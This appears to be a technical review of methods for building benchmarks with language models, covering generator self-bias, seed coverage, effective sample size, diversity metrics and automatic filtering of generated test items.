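*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studies self-bias in translation, where many answers can be good. In the main experiment, one model writes texts in a foreign language, every model translates them into English, and the model that wrote the texts grades the translations from 1 to 6. The experiment compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on 200 texts each in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Models have seen relatively little text in these languages and translate them imperfectly, whereas the grades on Chinese were so close to the maximum that there was almost no room for bias to show.

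Xu and colleagues turn the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and average them. They measure self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other models give it. A negative value means the model favours itself, which is the opposite of the sign convention in *SILENCER*. The table shows the average ranks.

| Translator | Ranked by Gemini | Ranked by GPT-4.1 | Ranked by Claude |
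|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude ranks itself at 1.123, while the other two models rank it at 1.564 and 1.782, an average of 1.673, so its self-bias is −0.550. All three models rank themselves first, though at most one of them can be the best translator. The ranks in each column add up to between 4 and 4.6 instead of the 6 expected without ties, which suggests that many translations tied and shared the better rank.

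Under this definition, a biased model makes its competitors look biased too. Suppose three models, A, B and C, are equally good. A always ranks itself first, so B and C have an average rank of 2.5 in its benchmark. B and C are fair and give every model an average rank of 2. B's self-bias should be 0, but A and C rank it at 2.5 and 2, an average of 2.25, so its measured self-bias is −0.25. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how much a model favours itself relative to its competitors, not how far its ranking is from the truth.

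They also tested the effects of writing the texts and judging the translations separately. To isolate writing, they kept the generated texts but had MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric developed at Google, grade the translations. To isolate judging, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| What the model does | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
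| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and judging compound, but the combined bias exceeds each separate one only for Claude. All three models were more biased when they did both than when they only wrote. Gemini and GPT-4.1, however, were most biased when they only judged. The comparison is inexact because the texts people wrote differed from the generated ones. Still, judging appears to be the larger source of bias for every model.

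### Repetitive texts and familiar patterns

Xu and colleagues suspected that models wrote texts full of their own habitual phrases and then translated those phrases unusually well. To measure how much a model repeats itself, they used chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how much two texts overlap in short sequences of characters. For each text by model A, they computed chrF with every text by model B and averaged the K highest scores (K = 5). The mean of these averages over all of A's texts is chrF@K. When A and B are the same model, chrF@K measures how much that model's texts resemble one another.

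GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 for similarity to one another, 32.3 to Gemini's and 31.6 to Claude's. Claude's and Gemini's Bemba texts were also most similar to other texts by the same model. This is good evidence that each model has recognizable habits, because texts by the same model were more alike even though only the comparisons between models included texts on the same topic. The differences were much smaller in English, where Claude's texts scored 36.9 with one another and 36.8 with Gemini's.

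Some texts broke down into repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole run as "various other activities". Xu and colleagues counted a text as degenerate if it contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, as did 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

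One proposed explanation is that a model repairs its own degenerate texts better than its competitors can, which would raise its score. The published percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its own 89 degenerate texts, GPT-4.1 from 8 of them and Claude from 5. A difference of 4 to 7 texts out of 400 can explain only a little of Gemini's self-bias, and repetition can't explain Claude's at all.

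A model can also favour itself by choosing what to write about. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with the text. When Gemini wrote both, its translations from Bemba had an average MetricX error of 2.73, compared with 8.49 when it wrote only the text, apparently because it avoided texts it couldn't translate. The change was much smaller for GPT-4.1 (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89). Self-bias remained when the models wrote only the text, so avoiding difficult texts can't be the whole explanation either.

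Style matters more in translation than in *SILENCER* because the answers are marked differently. In a multiple-choice mathematics test, a familiar style can help a model understand the question, but strong models usually understand it anyway, and the phrasing of their reasoning doesn't affect the mark. A translation is marked on its wording, so a model that favours its own phrasing can reward it directly when it judges, and there are no wrong answer keys to outweigh that effect. The languages also make style matter more, since a model is more likely to be confused by another model's strange Bemba than by its English.

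The models showed little self-bias when they wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, with values between −0.15 and 0.14. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the English texts. But the bias in judging also nearly disappeared in this direction, in an experiment where people had written all the texts. The variety of generated texts therefore can't be the only reason. Perhaps a model recognizes its own English translations more easily than its own Bemba ones.

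The same three models also wrote, answered and judged general chatbot questions. Gemini's self-bias was close to zero in English (−0.018) and strong in Bemba (−0.385), but GPT-4.1's was about the same in both (−0.205 and −0.218). Writing the questions in a widely used language therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test.

### Replacing the generator

A direct way to look for self-bias is to have another model rewrite the test and see which models then rank higher. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a test for LLM judges. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, one with a planted flaw. A judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw, and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the published version and ranked 2nd of 21 judges on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the items instead, GPT-5.5 fell to 7th and Opus rose from 11th to 3rd.

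The second version had only 107 usable pairs, against 652 in the first, and nobody had checked it by hand, so the exact ranks are uncertain. Still, the two models moved in the directions expected from self-bias, and the other 19 judges kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98). Part of the advantage may come from the answer key, because the generator decides what separates an "evasive" answer from a "disorganized" one, and the same model would probably make the same distinction when it judges.

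Other projects found little or no advantage, often where the generator had less control over the answer key. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tests models on artificial patient records. The correct answers come from structured data, and a language model only writes the notes. When GPT 5.3 rewrote the notes for 100 patients in place of Kimi 2.5, the correct answers stayed the same, and GPT did worse on its own wording. In *DevBench* (2026), three models from different companies each generated 684 programming tasks. After adjusting statistically for language, task type and each model's general ability, the study found no systematic advantage for models from the generator's family. *BenchBench*, another study of model-written tests, found modest family effects.

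A model can score lower on its own questions than on another model's and still have an advantage on them, if its own questions are harder. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded on 39% of scenarios written by Gemini and 31% of those it wrote itself, and concludes that it had no advantage on its own. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by about as much, from 35% to 26%, so GPT-5.4's scenarios were probably harder. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude was slightly larger on its own scenarios, at 5 percentage points compared with 4 on Gemini's.

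Comparing model families on a single generated test can also mislead. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) computes an index of how well the generator's family does against all other models on that family's test, and treats values near zero as a sign of no bias. But if the family is normally weaker than the others, matching their scores on its own test is an advantage. *MultivationBench* (2026) avoids this mistake by testing whether models from its generators' families, which were stronger overall, had a larger lead on the model-generated tasks than on the benchmark's definition tasks. It found no reliable difference.

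An earlier measure, the bias factor in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), needs no human-written test. It is a model's lead over the average model on the test it wrote, minus its average lead on tests that other models wrote. The values for six models were small and inconsistent across six datasets. The paper concludes that smaller models are more biased, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the two GPT models, the larger was more biased. The average printed for the larger Llama model, −0.095, is the sum of its six values. The correct average is −0.016, which makes the larger Llama slightly more biased than the smaller one. The smaller model was therefore more biased in only one of the three families.

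### Mixtures of generators

Maheshwari and colleagues recommend averaging the results of tests from several generators. Yuan and colleagues develop this idea into a complete method. The generators first pool their lists of topics, and each writes questions from the combined list. A randomly chosen generator then rewords each question. All the generators answer it, and the one that wrote it reconsiders the answer key after seeing their answers. The final test combines questions from every generator and is the same size as the original.

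Each generator's share of this mixture depends on how well its test agrees with the rest. The method starts with equal shares and calculates every model's score on the mixture. It then computes the Pearson correlation between these scores and the scores on each generator's test. This correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship. The new shares are proportional to the correlations, with negative correlations counted as almost zero, and the calculation repeats until the shares stop changing. Three tests with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would receive shares of 45%, 40% and 15% in the next round.

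The table shows what each step added, averaged over mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning.

| Test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.104 | 0.71 |
| With pooled topics, rewording and revised keys | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| With an equal mixture as well | 0.016 | 0.83 |
| With a weighted mixture instead | 0.007 | 0.86 |

The full method raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 across these results and those for a simpler way of generating questions. It used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

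Mixing accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in self-bias and most of the rise in correlation. The main results don't include a mixture of unmodified tests, so it is unclear how much the pooled topics, rewording and revised keys contribute when several generators are used. Going from three generators to seven reduced self-bias from 0.031 to 0.008, while quadrupling the number of questions in an equal mixture from the same generators left it at about 0.021.

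The low self-bias of a mixture is partly arithmetic. A model that writes a fifth of the questions has its advantage on only a fifth of them. If the generators were the only reference models, their average self-bias on a shared test would be zero, however bad the test was, because their relative scores always average 1. The experiments used a larger reference group, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The correlation with human-written tests is therefore better evidence that mixing helps.

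A mixture of questions can still be unfair to a model that wrote none of them. If five generators each have an advantage of 0.10 on their own questions, each keeps an advantage of roughly 0.02 over an outsider. Weighting by agreement also assumes the majority is right. If most generators share a fault, the method gives the least weight to the one without it.

### Revising keys, rewording and selecting texts

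Wrong keys appear to be the main cause of self-bias. Trying to correct them reduced self-bias, on its own, by 27% in language understanding but only 8% in mathematics, probably because most of the wrong keys remained. By o3-mini's judgement, the share of correct mathematics keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and Gemini's keys became slightly worse.

Other models can't correct a mistake that they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Having models vote on the answer key would have the same weakness. It could even lower the measured self-bias without making the key more accurate, by replacing a mistake that only the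 generator makes with one that most models make. The generator would lose its advantage, but a correct answer would still be marked wrong.

Having other models reword the questions reduced self-bias by 11% in mathematics and 5% in language understanding, and made no difference in commonsense reasoning. This fits the small effect of style in tests with a fixed answer key. Rewording can affect one system more than others. In *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the score of a content filter from the generator's model family fell from 97% to 94% after other models paraphrased the generated items, while no other system's score changed materially. Xu and colleagues warn that the model doing the rewording may introduce its own bias.

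To test whether selecting more varied texts reduces self-bias, the researchers took the 50 of each model's 200 texts that least resembled the rest by chrF@K and compared them with 50 random ones. With MetricX as the judge, self-bias shrank from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and went from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. When the models judged the translations themselves, the selection reduced Gemini's self-bias but made almost no difference to the other two. A benchmark builder who selects varied texts therefore still needs an independent judge.

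Leaving the generator out of the ranking is enough for many purposes. In *RankJudge*, changing the generator barely affected the order of the other judges. Xu and colleagues also found that Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three open models in the same order, because the differences in quality were large. Ranking the generator itself requires a test written by another model or a person.

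## How seed data limits what the questions cover

Switching generators changes a test's wording and its mistakes, but if the seed data stays the same, the questions will probably cover much the same topics. Seed data comes in three main kinds, and a generator takes something different from each.

Example questions mainly provide a form for the generator to follow, including length, difficulty and kind of reasoning. A generator given three multiple-choice questions about railway fares will write more multiple-choice questions, usually about fares or a closely related topic.

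A topic description, such as "bicycles on trains", names a subject but gives no facts. The generator has to supply the facts from its training, so its questions tend to cover whatever people most often write about that subject. The list of topics can also have gaps. *BenchBench* (2026), for example, takes its topic descriptions from existing benchmarks and so inherits their coverage and biases.

A generator can't reliably ask about facts that its source documents leave out. *It's All Training* (2026) describes generating a complete set of training data for language models from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and calls those articles "a hard ceiling" on what a model can know. The researchers picked articles relevant to English-speaking readers, and that choice shaped the data they generated in other languages. The number of pages on each subject also matters, because a generator that writes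 the same number of questions about every page will ask most about the subjects with the most pages. This may be why class schedules were much rarer in the generated questions in Warsaw than in the students' own.

### Why generated questions resemble one another

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given its prompt. Benchmark builders include example questions in the prompt because they make similar text more likely. After a word problem about apples in a shop, the model is more likely to write one about pears at a market than one about tide tables. Builders also often request questions separately, so the model has no record of what it has already written and starts from the same probabilities each time.

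If the generator has probability p of choosing a certain topic each time it writes an item, the chance that n items all miss the topic is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000, a set of 500 items will miss the topic 61% of the time. A set of 5,000 will almost certainly include it, but in only about five items.

Chatbot training narrows the choice further. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is then trained to follow requests and give good replies, which tends to concentrate its output on a few typical answers. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Each version saw three examples and wrote 500 messages in the style of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups, choosing the group for each message itself.

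The base model covered 19 of the 20 groups and the instruction-tuned model covered 14. (A figure caption in the paper gives 60%, which would be 12.) If the instruction-tuned model had chosen evenly, the chance of missing any particular group would have been less than one in 100 billion, so the missing groups must be ones it hardly ever picks. It covered fewer groups even though it ran at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random.

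### From 170 real bugs to 4,275 generated ones

*RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) recorded which real examples each generated item was based on, to measure what the generator kept and what it lost. Each item was meant to be a pair of Java methods (named blocks of code that each do one job), one with a bug that can crash the program and the other with the repair.

Four public collections held 3,202 recorded bugs, and in 938 of them the program had failed with the right kind of error. The researchers kept only the bugs whose repair changed a single method and clearly removed the error, which left 170 pairs of bug and repair. Of these, 87 involved NullPointerException, which occurs when code tries to use an object that doesn't exist. Only 8 involved IllegalStateException, which occurs when code calls a method on an object at the wrong time.

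For each new pair, Eslamloo and Roy gave Claude Opus 4.7 one or two real pairs with the changed lines marked. They asked for the same kinds of mistake and repair in new code on a different subject, usually with a target length. Another language model checked the 4,900 candidates and passed 4,275, some of them after one attempt to correct the repair. Eslamloo and Roy intend the pairs mainly for training and analysis rather than for ranking models, but a benchmark made this way would also depend on its seeds.

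The generated collection is much better balanced than the real one, with 976 NullPointerException pairs and 405 IllegalStateException pairs. But those 405 all come from 8 real pairs, about 50 from each, compared with about 11 from each real NullPointerException pair, so the number of distinct mistakes is still unbalanced. The collection also has no bugs whose repair involves several methods, because the researchers removed them before generation began.

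Eslamloo and Roy had GPT-4o write methods with NullPointerException bugs, with and without real examples, to measure what the examples contribute. The median method had 3 statements without examples and 9, the same as the real methods, with examples and a target length. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the target length.

Real examples made less difference to validity. About 84% of pairs generated from examples passed the check at the first attempt, compared with 86% in an earlier collection that GPT-4o had written without examples. The main exception was IllegalArgumentException, where 81% passed with examples and 36% without. Without examples, the model often wrote a "repair" that introduced the error.

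When the examples had fewer than 15 statements, the median generated method was about as long as its example. When they had more than 25, it was only about 81% as long, although most of the prompts gave a target length. The generated code also had fewer operations unrelated to the bug. For example, real methods with a NullPointerException contained an average of 0.46 casts, which tell the program to treat an object as a different type, while the generated ones contained 0.07. Eslamloo and Roy made 85 comparisons of this kind, of which 11 showed a reliable difference, and in all 11 the generated code had less of the feature. The equivalent in a mathematics exam would be a word problem that keeps the calculation but leaves out the irrelevant numbers.

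The missing code did not make the bugs clearly easier to find. When GPT-5.5 saw both versions of a method, it picked out the faulty one in 98.2% of real pairs and 96.7% of generated ones. However, a difference is hard to detect when both scores are this high, and a task that showed only one version might have given a different result.

Eslamloo and Roy also found that the generated methods were close to the real ones on seven measures of size and structure. Their main comparison left out 13 real pairs with unusually long methods, because the generator had simplified such methods in early trials. Including those pairs increased the distance between the two collections by 72–95% on four of the measures, though the distance was still fairly small. A builder who compares generated items only with seeds that the generator handled well will overestimate the resemblance.

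### Items from one seed in both training and testing

Eslamloo and Roy trained classifiers on their collection that take a single method as input and predict whether it contains the bug. They measured success by ROC-AUC, called AUROC in *EvalDetectBench*. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, scored 0.83 on the real methods after training on the generated ones, but its training data included descendants of the test methods. When the researchers removed those descendants, seven types of classifier, including the random forest, scored between 0.55 and 0.61. A random forest trained on other real bugs scored about 0.64. Most of the apparent skill therefore came from training on descendants of the test methods. The smaller training set doesn't explain the drop, because the random forest still scored 0.81 when trained on a reduced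 set that kept the descendants.

The generator had not copied any of the real methods. Even the most similar pair of generated and real methods shared fewer than half of their five-token sequences. A near-duplicate filter would therefore not have prevented the problem.

A builder may publish part of a generated benchmark and keep the rest hidden to check whether developers have trained on the public part. With ten items per seed and a random split into equal halves, about 99.8% of seeds will have items in both parts. Training on the public items will then raise a model's score on the hidden ones too, even if the model is no better with new cases. To avoid this, the builder has to keep all the items from each seed in the same part.

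### How much information related items contain

Related items also make a score less precise than the length of the test suggests. If a builder generates 100 items from each of 40 seeds, a model that misunderstands the rule behind one seed will probably get many of that seed's items wrong, so those 100 results partly repeat the same measurement.

Let n be the total number of items, m the number per seed, and r the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same seed. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated items that would give an equally precise score:

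effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With r = 0.2, the 4,000 items are worth 4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 192.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one result has variance σ², the average of m results from the same seed has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. Averaging over k unrelated seeds divides this by k, and km = n, so the variance of the whole score is σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. The score on a test of N unrelated items would have variance σ²/N, and setting the two equal gives the formula. As m grows, the variance of the score falls towards σ²r/k, so the effective sample size can't exceed k/r, which is 40/0.2 = 200 here.

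| Seeds | Items per seed | Total items | Effective sample size (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 143 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 192 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 199 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,429 |

A set of 4,000 items with an effective sample size of 192 measures a model's score only as precisely as 192 unrelated items would. For a model that scores 80%, the margin of error is 5.7 points either way, compared with about 1.2 points for 4,000 unrelated items. Increasing the set to 40,000 items from the same seeds adds the equivalent of only 7 unrelated items, while spreading the original 4,000 over ten times as many seeds adds more than 1,200.

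Even small correlations between items from the same seed can substantially reduce the effective sample size when each seed has many items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests whose prompts come from templates and families of paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

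Questions written from the same seed can also be very highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) built 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by experts. The correlation between questions from the same rule was 0.87–0.91, which gives an effective sample size of about 130 unrelated questions. The best model scored 73.6%, and the margin of error on such a score is roughly 7.6 points with 130 unrelated questions, compared with 1.1 points with 6,690. Comparisons between models can be more precise because all the models answer the same questions, but *DiagnosticIQ* still could not separate the top three, which scored within one point of each other.

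A program assembled these questions from fixed templates, so questions from the same rule are probably more alike than a language model's variations would be. But a builder who uses a language model still has to measure the correlation between questions rather than assume it is low.

Tests without seeds largely avoid the problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives a similar limit for votes in which people compare two chatbots' replies. It finds that correcting for this limit makes almost no difference in data from Arena, a public voting site, because Arena's users rarely submit the same prompt.

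Benchmark builders can at least report uncertainty correctly by accounting for shared seeds. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, uses 600 requests derived from 60 seeds. It reports each model's score with a margin of error that treats requests from the same seed as related. This requires only a record of which seed each request came from.

### Gaps that more items can't fill

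The effective sample size describes precision only for the kinds of situation the seeds cover. Suppose 20% of railway passengers' questions are about missed connections, which the compensation leaflet doesn't mention. A chatbot answers 90% of the other questions correctly, but only 50% of those about missed connections. Its true success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, but a test generated from the leaflet will show about 90%. More items from the same leaflet will only narrow the margin of error around 90%, making the wrong figure look more certain.

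The ranking can be wrong as well. A second chatbot that answers 86% of both kinds of question correctly is the better choice, but it will score 4 points lower than the first on the test.

An uneven mix of questions is easier to deal with than a gap, because users can give more weight to a topic with few questions but not to one with none. In *DiagnosticIQ*, 58% of the questions are about air handling units, which circulate air in large buildings, because the experts had written the most rules for them. De Silva and colleagues kept the imbalance because these units are the most common equipment at the sites, but they also provide a score that balances the types of equipment. Someone who mainly maintains boilers can give the boiler questions more weight.

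### What diversity scores measure

Builders often use a diversity score as evidence of broad coverage. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, developed one called DCScore, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. It turns each item into an embedding and computes the similarity Kᵢⱼ between every pair of items i and j. It then treats each item as a small classification problem, in which the task is to pick the item out from all the others. The probability of picking item i correctly is

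Pᵢᵢ = exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ),

where τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. DCScore is the sum of these probabilities over all the items. Suppose two questions are identical and a third is completely different. Each of the identical questions has a probability of about 0.5, and the third has a probability close to 1 if τ is small, so the score is about 2. In principle, a set of n items scores 1 if they are all identical and n if they are all distinct. Duplicating a whole set leaves its score unchanged.

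Zhu, Zhang and colleagues generated texts at different temperatures and found that DCScore rose with temperature, with rank correlations above 0.97. Its rank correlations with people's judgements of diversity were between 0.79 and 0.90. So it is a good measure of how much the items differ from one another, but it doesn't measure how well they cover the test's intended subject. A thousand varied questions about fares would score well even if none mentioned missed connections.

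In another experiment in the same paper, training data generated with examples at the lowest temperature had a DCScore of 1,376, compared with 482 for data generated without them. Yet classifiers trained on the more diverse data were less accurate (70.1% against 89.1%), so the two sets must have differed in other ways too. Among sets generated by the same method, accuracy rose with diversity.

Making a generated set more diverse can even make it less like the data it is meant to imitate. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated a collection of five-sentence stories. They varied the diversity of the generated stories by changing the number of seed topics, such as "Betrayal" and "Horror", which were also generated. The KL divergence between the generated and real stories, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit, was 2.45 for the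 least diverse set and 3.02 for the most diverse. The longer lists of topics had apparently added kinds of story that were rare in the real collection.

For questions about long texts, the same researchers found the opposite problem. On a map of the embeddings, even their most diverse set of generated questions and answers covered only a small part of the area that the real ones did. This evidence is weaker, because the KL divergence was close to zero for all of these sets, and a two-dimensional map of 1,000 points can be misleading.

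Checking whether individual items look real doesn't reveal narrow coverage either, and may favour it. In *BARE*, a language model judge saw one generated item among three real ones and had to identify the generated one as the worst. Random guessing would miss it 75% of the time, but the judge missed it considerably more often for some generated sets. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues explain that real collections include unusual items, which a judge can mistake for generated ones. A generator that writes only typical questions can therefore pass the check more easily than one that also covers unusual cases.

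To measure coverage, a builder needs a reference set that represents the target. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, use one to separate two kinds of mismatch. Let N be the average distance from a generated item to the nearest real one, and W the smallest average distance that the generated items would have to move to match the distribution of the real ones. With κ as the average distance between two real items,

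fidelity = exp(−N/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ).

Suppose the real questions form four tight groups of equal size, all equally far apart, and the generated questions all fall in the same group. Fidelity is 1, because each generated question is next to a real one, but diversity is 0.37. Diversity rises to 0.51 if the generated questions are split evenly between two groups, and to 1 if they are split evenly among all four. DCScore would be somewhat higher if the generated questions varied within the one group, or if some of them formed a fifth group that contains no real questions.

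The reference set has to be independent of the seeds. If a builder compares items generated from the railway leaflet with other questions based on that leaflet, both sets will lack questions about missed connections, and the diversity score will look excellent despite this gap.

### What each remedy adds

More real seeds add both precision and coverage, provided they aren't too similar to the existing ones. Going from 40 seeds to 80 raises the effective sample size of a 4,000-item test from 192 to 370, and the new seeds can include situations that the old ones missed. Wang and colleagues generated versions of GSM8K from 0.1% to 10% of its problems. Versions made from more seeds had higher diversity, measured against the original, and about the same fidelity. Models trained on the more diverse versions did better on real GSM8K problems. However, real seeds are hard to obtain. Eslamloo and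 Roy had to go through more than 3,000 bugs to find their 170 pairs.

New documents are often easier to find than new questions, and they add facts and situations that rewording the old questions cannot. For example, a page about missed connections would fill the gap in the railway test.

Topic quotas make the generator write about subjects it would otherwise neglect. The industry association MLCommons uses such quotas in AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. It has two sets of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 per set for each of 12 hazard types (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). The quotas guarantee that every listed hazard is covered, but they can't add unlisted hazards or ensure variety within each type. Equal quotas also give rare and common hazards the same weight in the overall score.

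Finer quotas can help with variety inside a topic. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026), the generator followed a scheme that experts helped design. Practitioners judged that 40% of the resulting examples lacked sufficient context, compared with 87% of those generated without the scheme. The diversity metrics did not differ significantly between the two sets, so a builder relying on them would have missed the improvement.

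Base models add topics that an instruction-tuned model rarely chooses. In *BARE*, the average similarity between generated mathematics problems was 0.31 for the base model and 0.42 for the instruction-tuned one, and emails and newsgroup messages showed the same pattern. For programming questions, the base model's average was higher (0.47, against 0.39 for the instruction-tuned model) because it repeated phrases from its examples. Base models also write more faulty items, so *BARE* used an instruction-tuned model to correct each one while keeping its basic idea. In a benchmark, this correction could bring the instruction-tuned model's usual style back into the questions.

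Zhu, Asawa and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't make an instruction-tuned model's output as varied as a base model's, though their figures are less clear. When GPT-4o wrote several different emails in one reply, instead of one at a time, the average similarity between emails fell from 0.57 to 0.36, almost the same as the base model's 0.35. Giving GPT-4o personas made its mathematics problems as varied as the base model's by this measure, but mostly by changing the story around the problem rather than the mathematics.

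Small changes to existing prompts add the least. They can show whether a model's answer depends on the exact wording, which is useful in a safety test, but they don't add new situations. The effective sample size stays below k/r however many variants there are. AILuminate's suppliers could submit variants of new seed prompts if they weren't essentially the same prompt. But its developers also list "prompt perturbation bulking", or enlarging a test through small changes to root prompts, among the ways a benchmark can fail. One safeguard they list is to report the test's size as the number of root prompts and templates. A later study, *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), extended this kind of list to 57 possible failures and applied it to 26 popular benchmarks. All of them had a significant risk in at least one of five areas, which include comprehensiveness.

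Variants can also weaken AILuminate's separation between practice and grading. Developers can obtain one of its two prompt sets for practice, while the other stays confidential and determines the grades. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so prompts from one seed could appear in both. A developer who trained on the practice prompts might therefore gain an advantage on the confidential set. Ghosh and colleagues don't report measuring this effect. However, MLCommons required suppliers to provide the template for any prompt generated from a seed, so it should be possible to keep related prompts in the same set.

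## Automatic filtering and what it misses

Automatic filtering can raise the share of items that are well formed and have correct answer keys, but it can't fill gaps left by the seed data because it only removes items. The checks range from simple rules that need almost no computation to programs that work out the answer, and most benchmark builders combine several.

### Format rules and duplicate removal

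A format rule is a check that a program can apply without understanding the question. *BenchBench*, which compares language models as writers of benchmarks, requires a single letter as the key of an ordinary multiple-choice item, a list of letters where several options are correct, and an explanation of at least ten characters. Such rules catch missing options and truncated replies, but they miss any wrong key that has the right form. Builders rarely lose a sound item to these rules, because a program can usually repair a key written as "B." instead of "B".

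More specific rules catch more bad questions but also discard more good ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchMaker, a system that writes a test from a short description of what the test should measure. A sample question in the paper's preprint (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), about the balconies of an apartment building, refers to a diagram that doesn't exist. A rule against the word "diagram" in text-only tests would have caught this question, but it would also discard a sound question about what a Venn diagram shows.

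Duplicate removal drops questions whose words or embeddings are too similar. It catches a fare question repeated with a different price, but keeps questions that are worded differently and test the same thing. BenchMaker gives the generator randomly chosen attributes for each question, has it write five candidates, and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the examples in the prompt. In mathematics, these steps raised a measure of vocabulary diversity from 7.1 to 8.6. Yuan and colleagues also measured how often a model answers one of two questions correctly and the other incorrectly, averaged over 21 models and all pairs of questions. That figure stayed at about 0.37, so the more varied wording did not reveal more differences in what the models could do.

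Duplicate filters can also discard some of the most useful items. If one railway question has a passenger arriving 75 minutes late and another has the same passenger arriving 55 minutes late, the pair tests whether a chatbot applies the 60-minute threshold. The two questions differ by a single number, so a strict filter would drop one of them. It would also drop CondaQA's edited passages, where changing a few words reverses the answer.

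### A second model answers the question

A builder can have another model answer each question without seeing the key, and discard the question if that answer differs from the key. This catches many wrong keys but passes faulty questions whose intended answer is easy to guess. The balcony question would probably pass, because its formula gives every balcony an area of 14 square metres and a model can answer it without the diagram. The railway question about a €40 ticket would probably pass too, if the second model also assumes that the ticket is a single.

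The filter also passes wrong keys when both models make the same mistake. Suppose a generator gives 100 of 1,000 items a wrong key. The checking model correctly answers 90% of the other 900 but only half of the 100, since questions the generator got wrong are likely to be hard. When the checker gets one of these wrong, it chooses the generator's wrong answer 60% of the time, the rate that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models on one leaderboard. The filter then keeps 810 sound items and 30 faulty ones, so 3.6% of the remaining items have wrong keys. If the checker had chosen at random among three wrong options, about 17 faulty items would have passed.

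The filter in this example rejects 160 items, and more than half of them (90) are sound. Most of those 90 were too hard for the checker.

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, reduce this loss by checking easy parts before combining them into a hard problem. Their CHASE method builds a long arithmetic problem from short ones. If the answer to the first part is that Jack has 4 pens, the generator writes a second part in which Jill has three times as many and asks how many she has. Two other models must both reach the generator's answer to the new part before it is added to the problem. Each part is about as hard as a GSM8K problem, which both models solve well, so a disagreement is more likely to mean that the generator's answer is wrong than that the question is hard.

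When the researchers instead had a model directly make GSM8K problems more complicated, 34 of the 100 results they read contained an error, compared with 7 of 100 problems made with CHASE. In one of those 7, the answer key didn't match the problem, and both checkers missed the error. Patel and colleagues suggest using more and stronger checkers, which would help to the extent that the checkers make different mistakes.

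### A language model as judge

An LLM judge reads the question with its answer key and decides whether the item is sound. Unlike a model that only answers the question, it can report ambiguity, missing information or an irrelevant topic. But because it has seen the answer it is checking, it may accept reasoning that it would not have produced itself.

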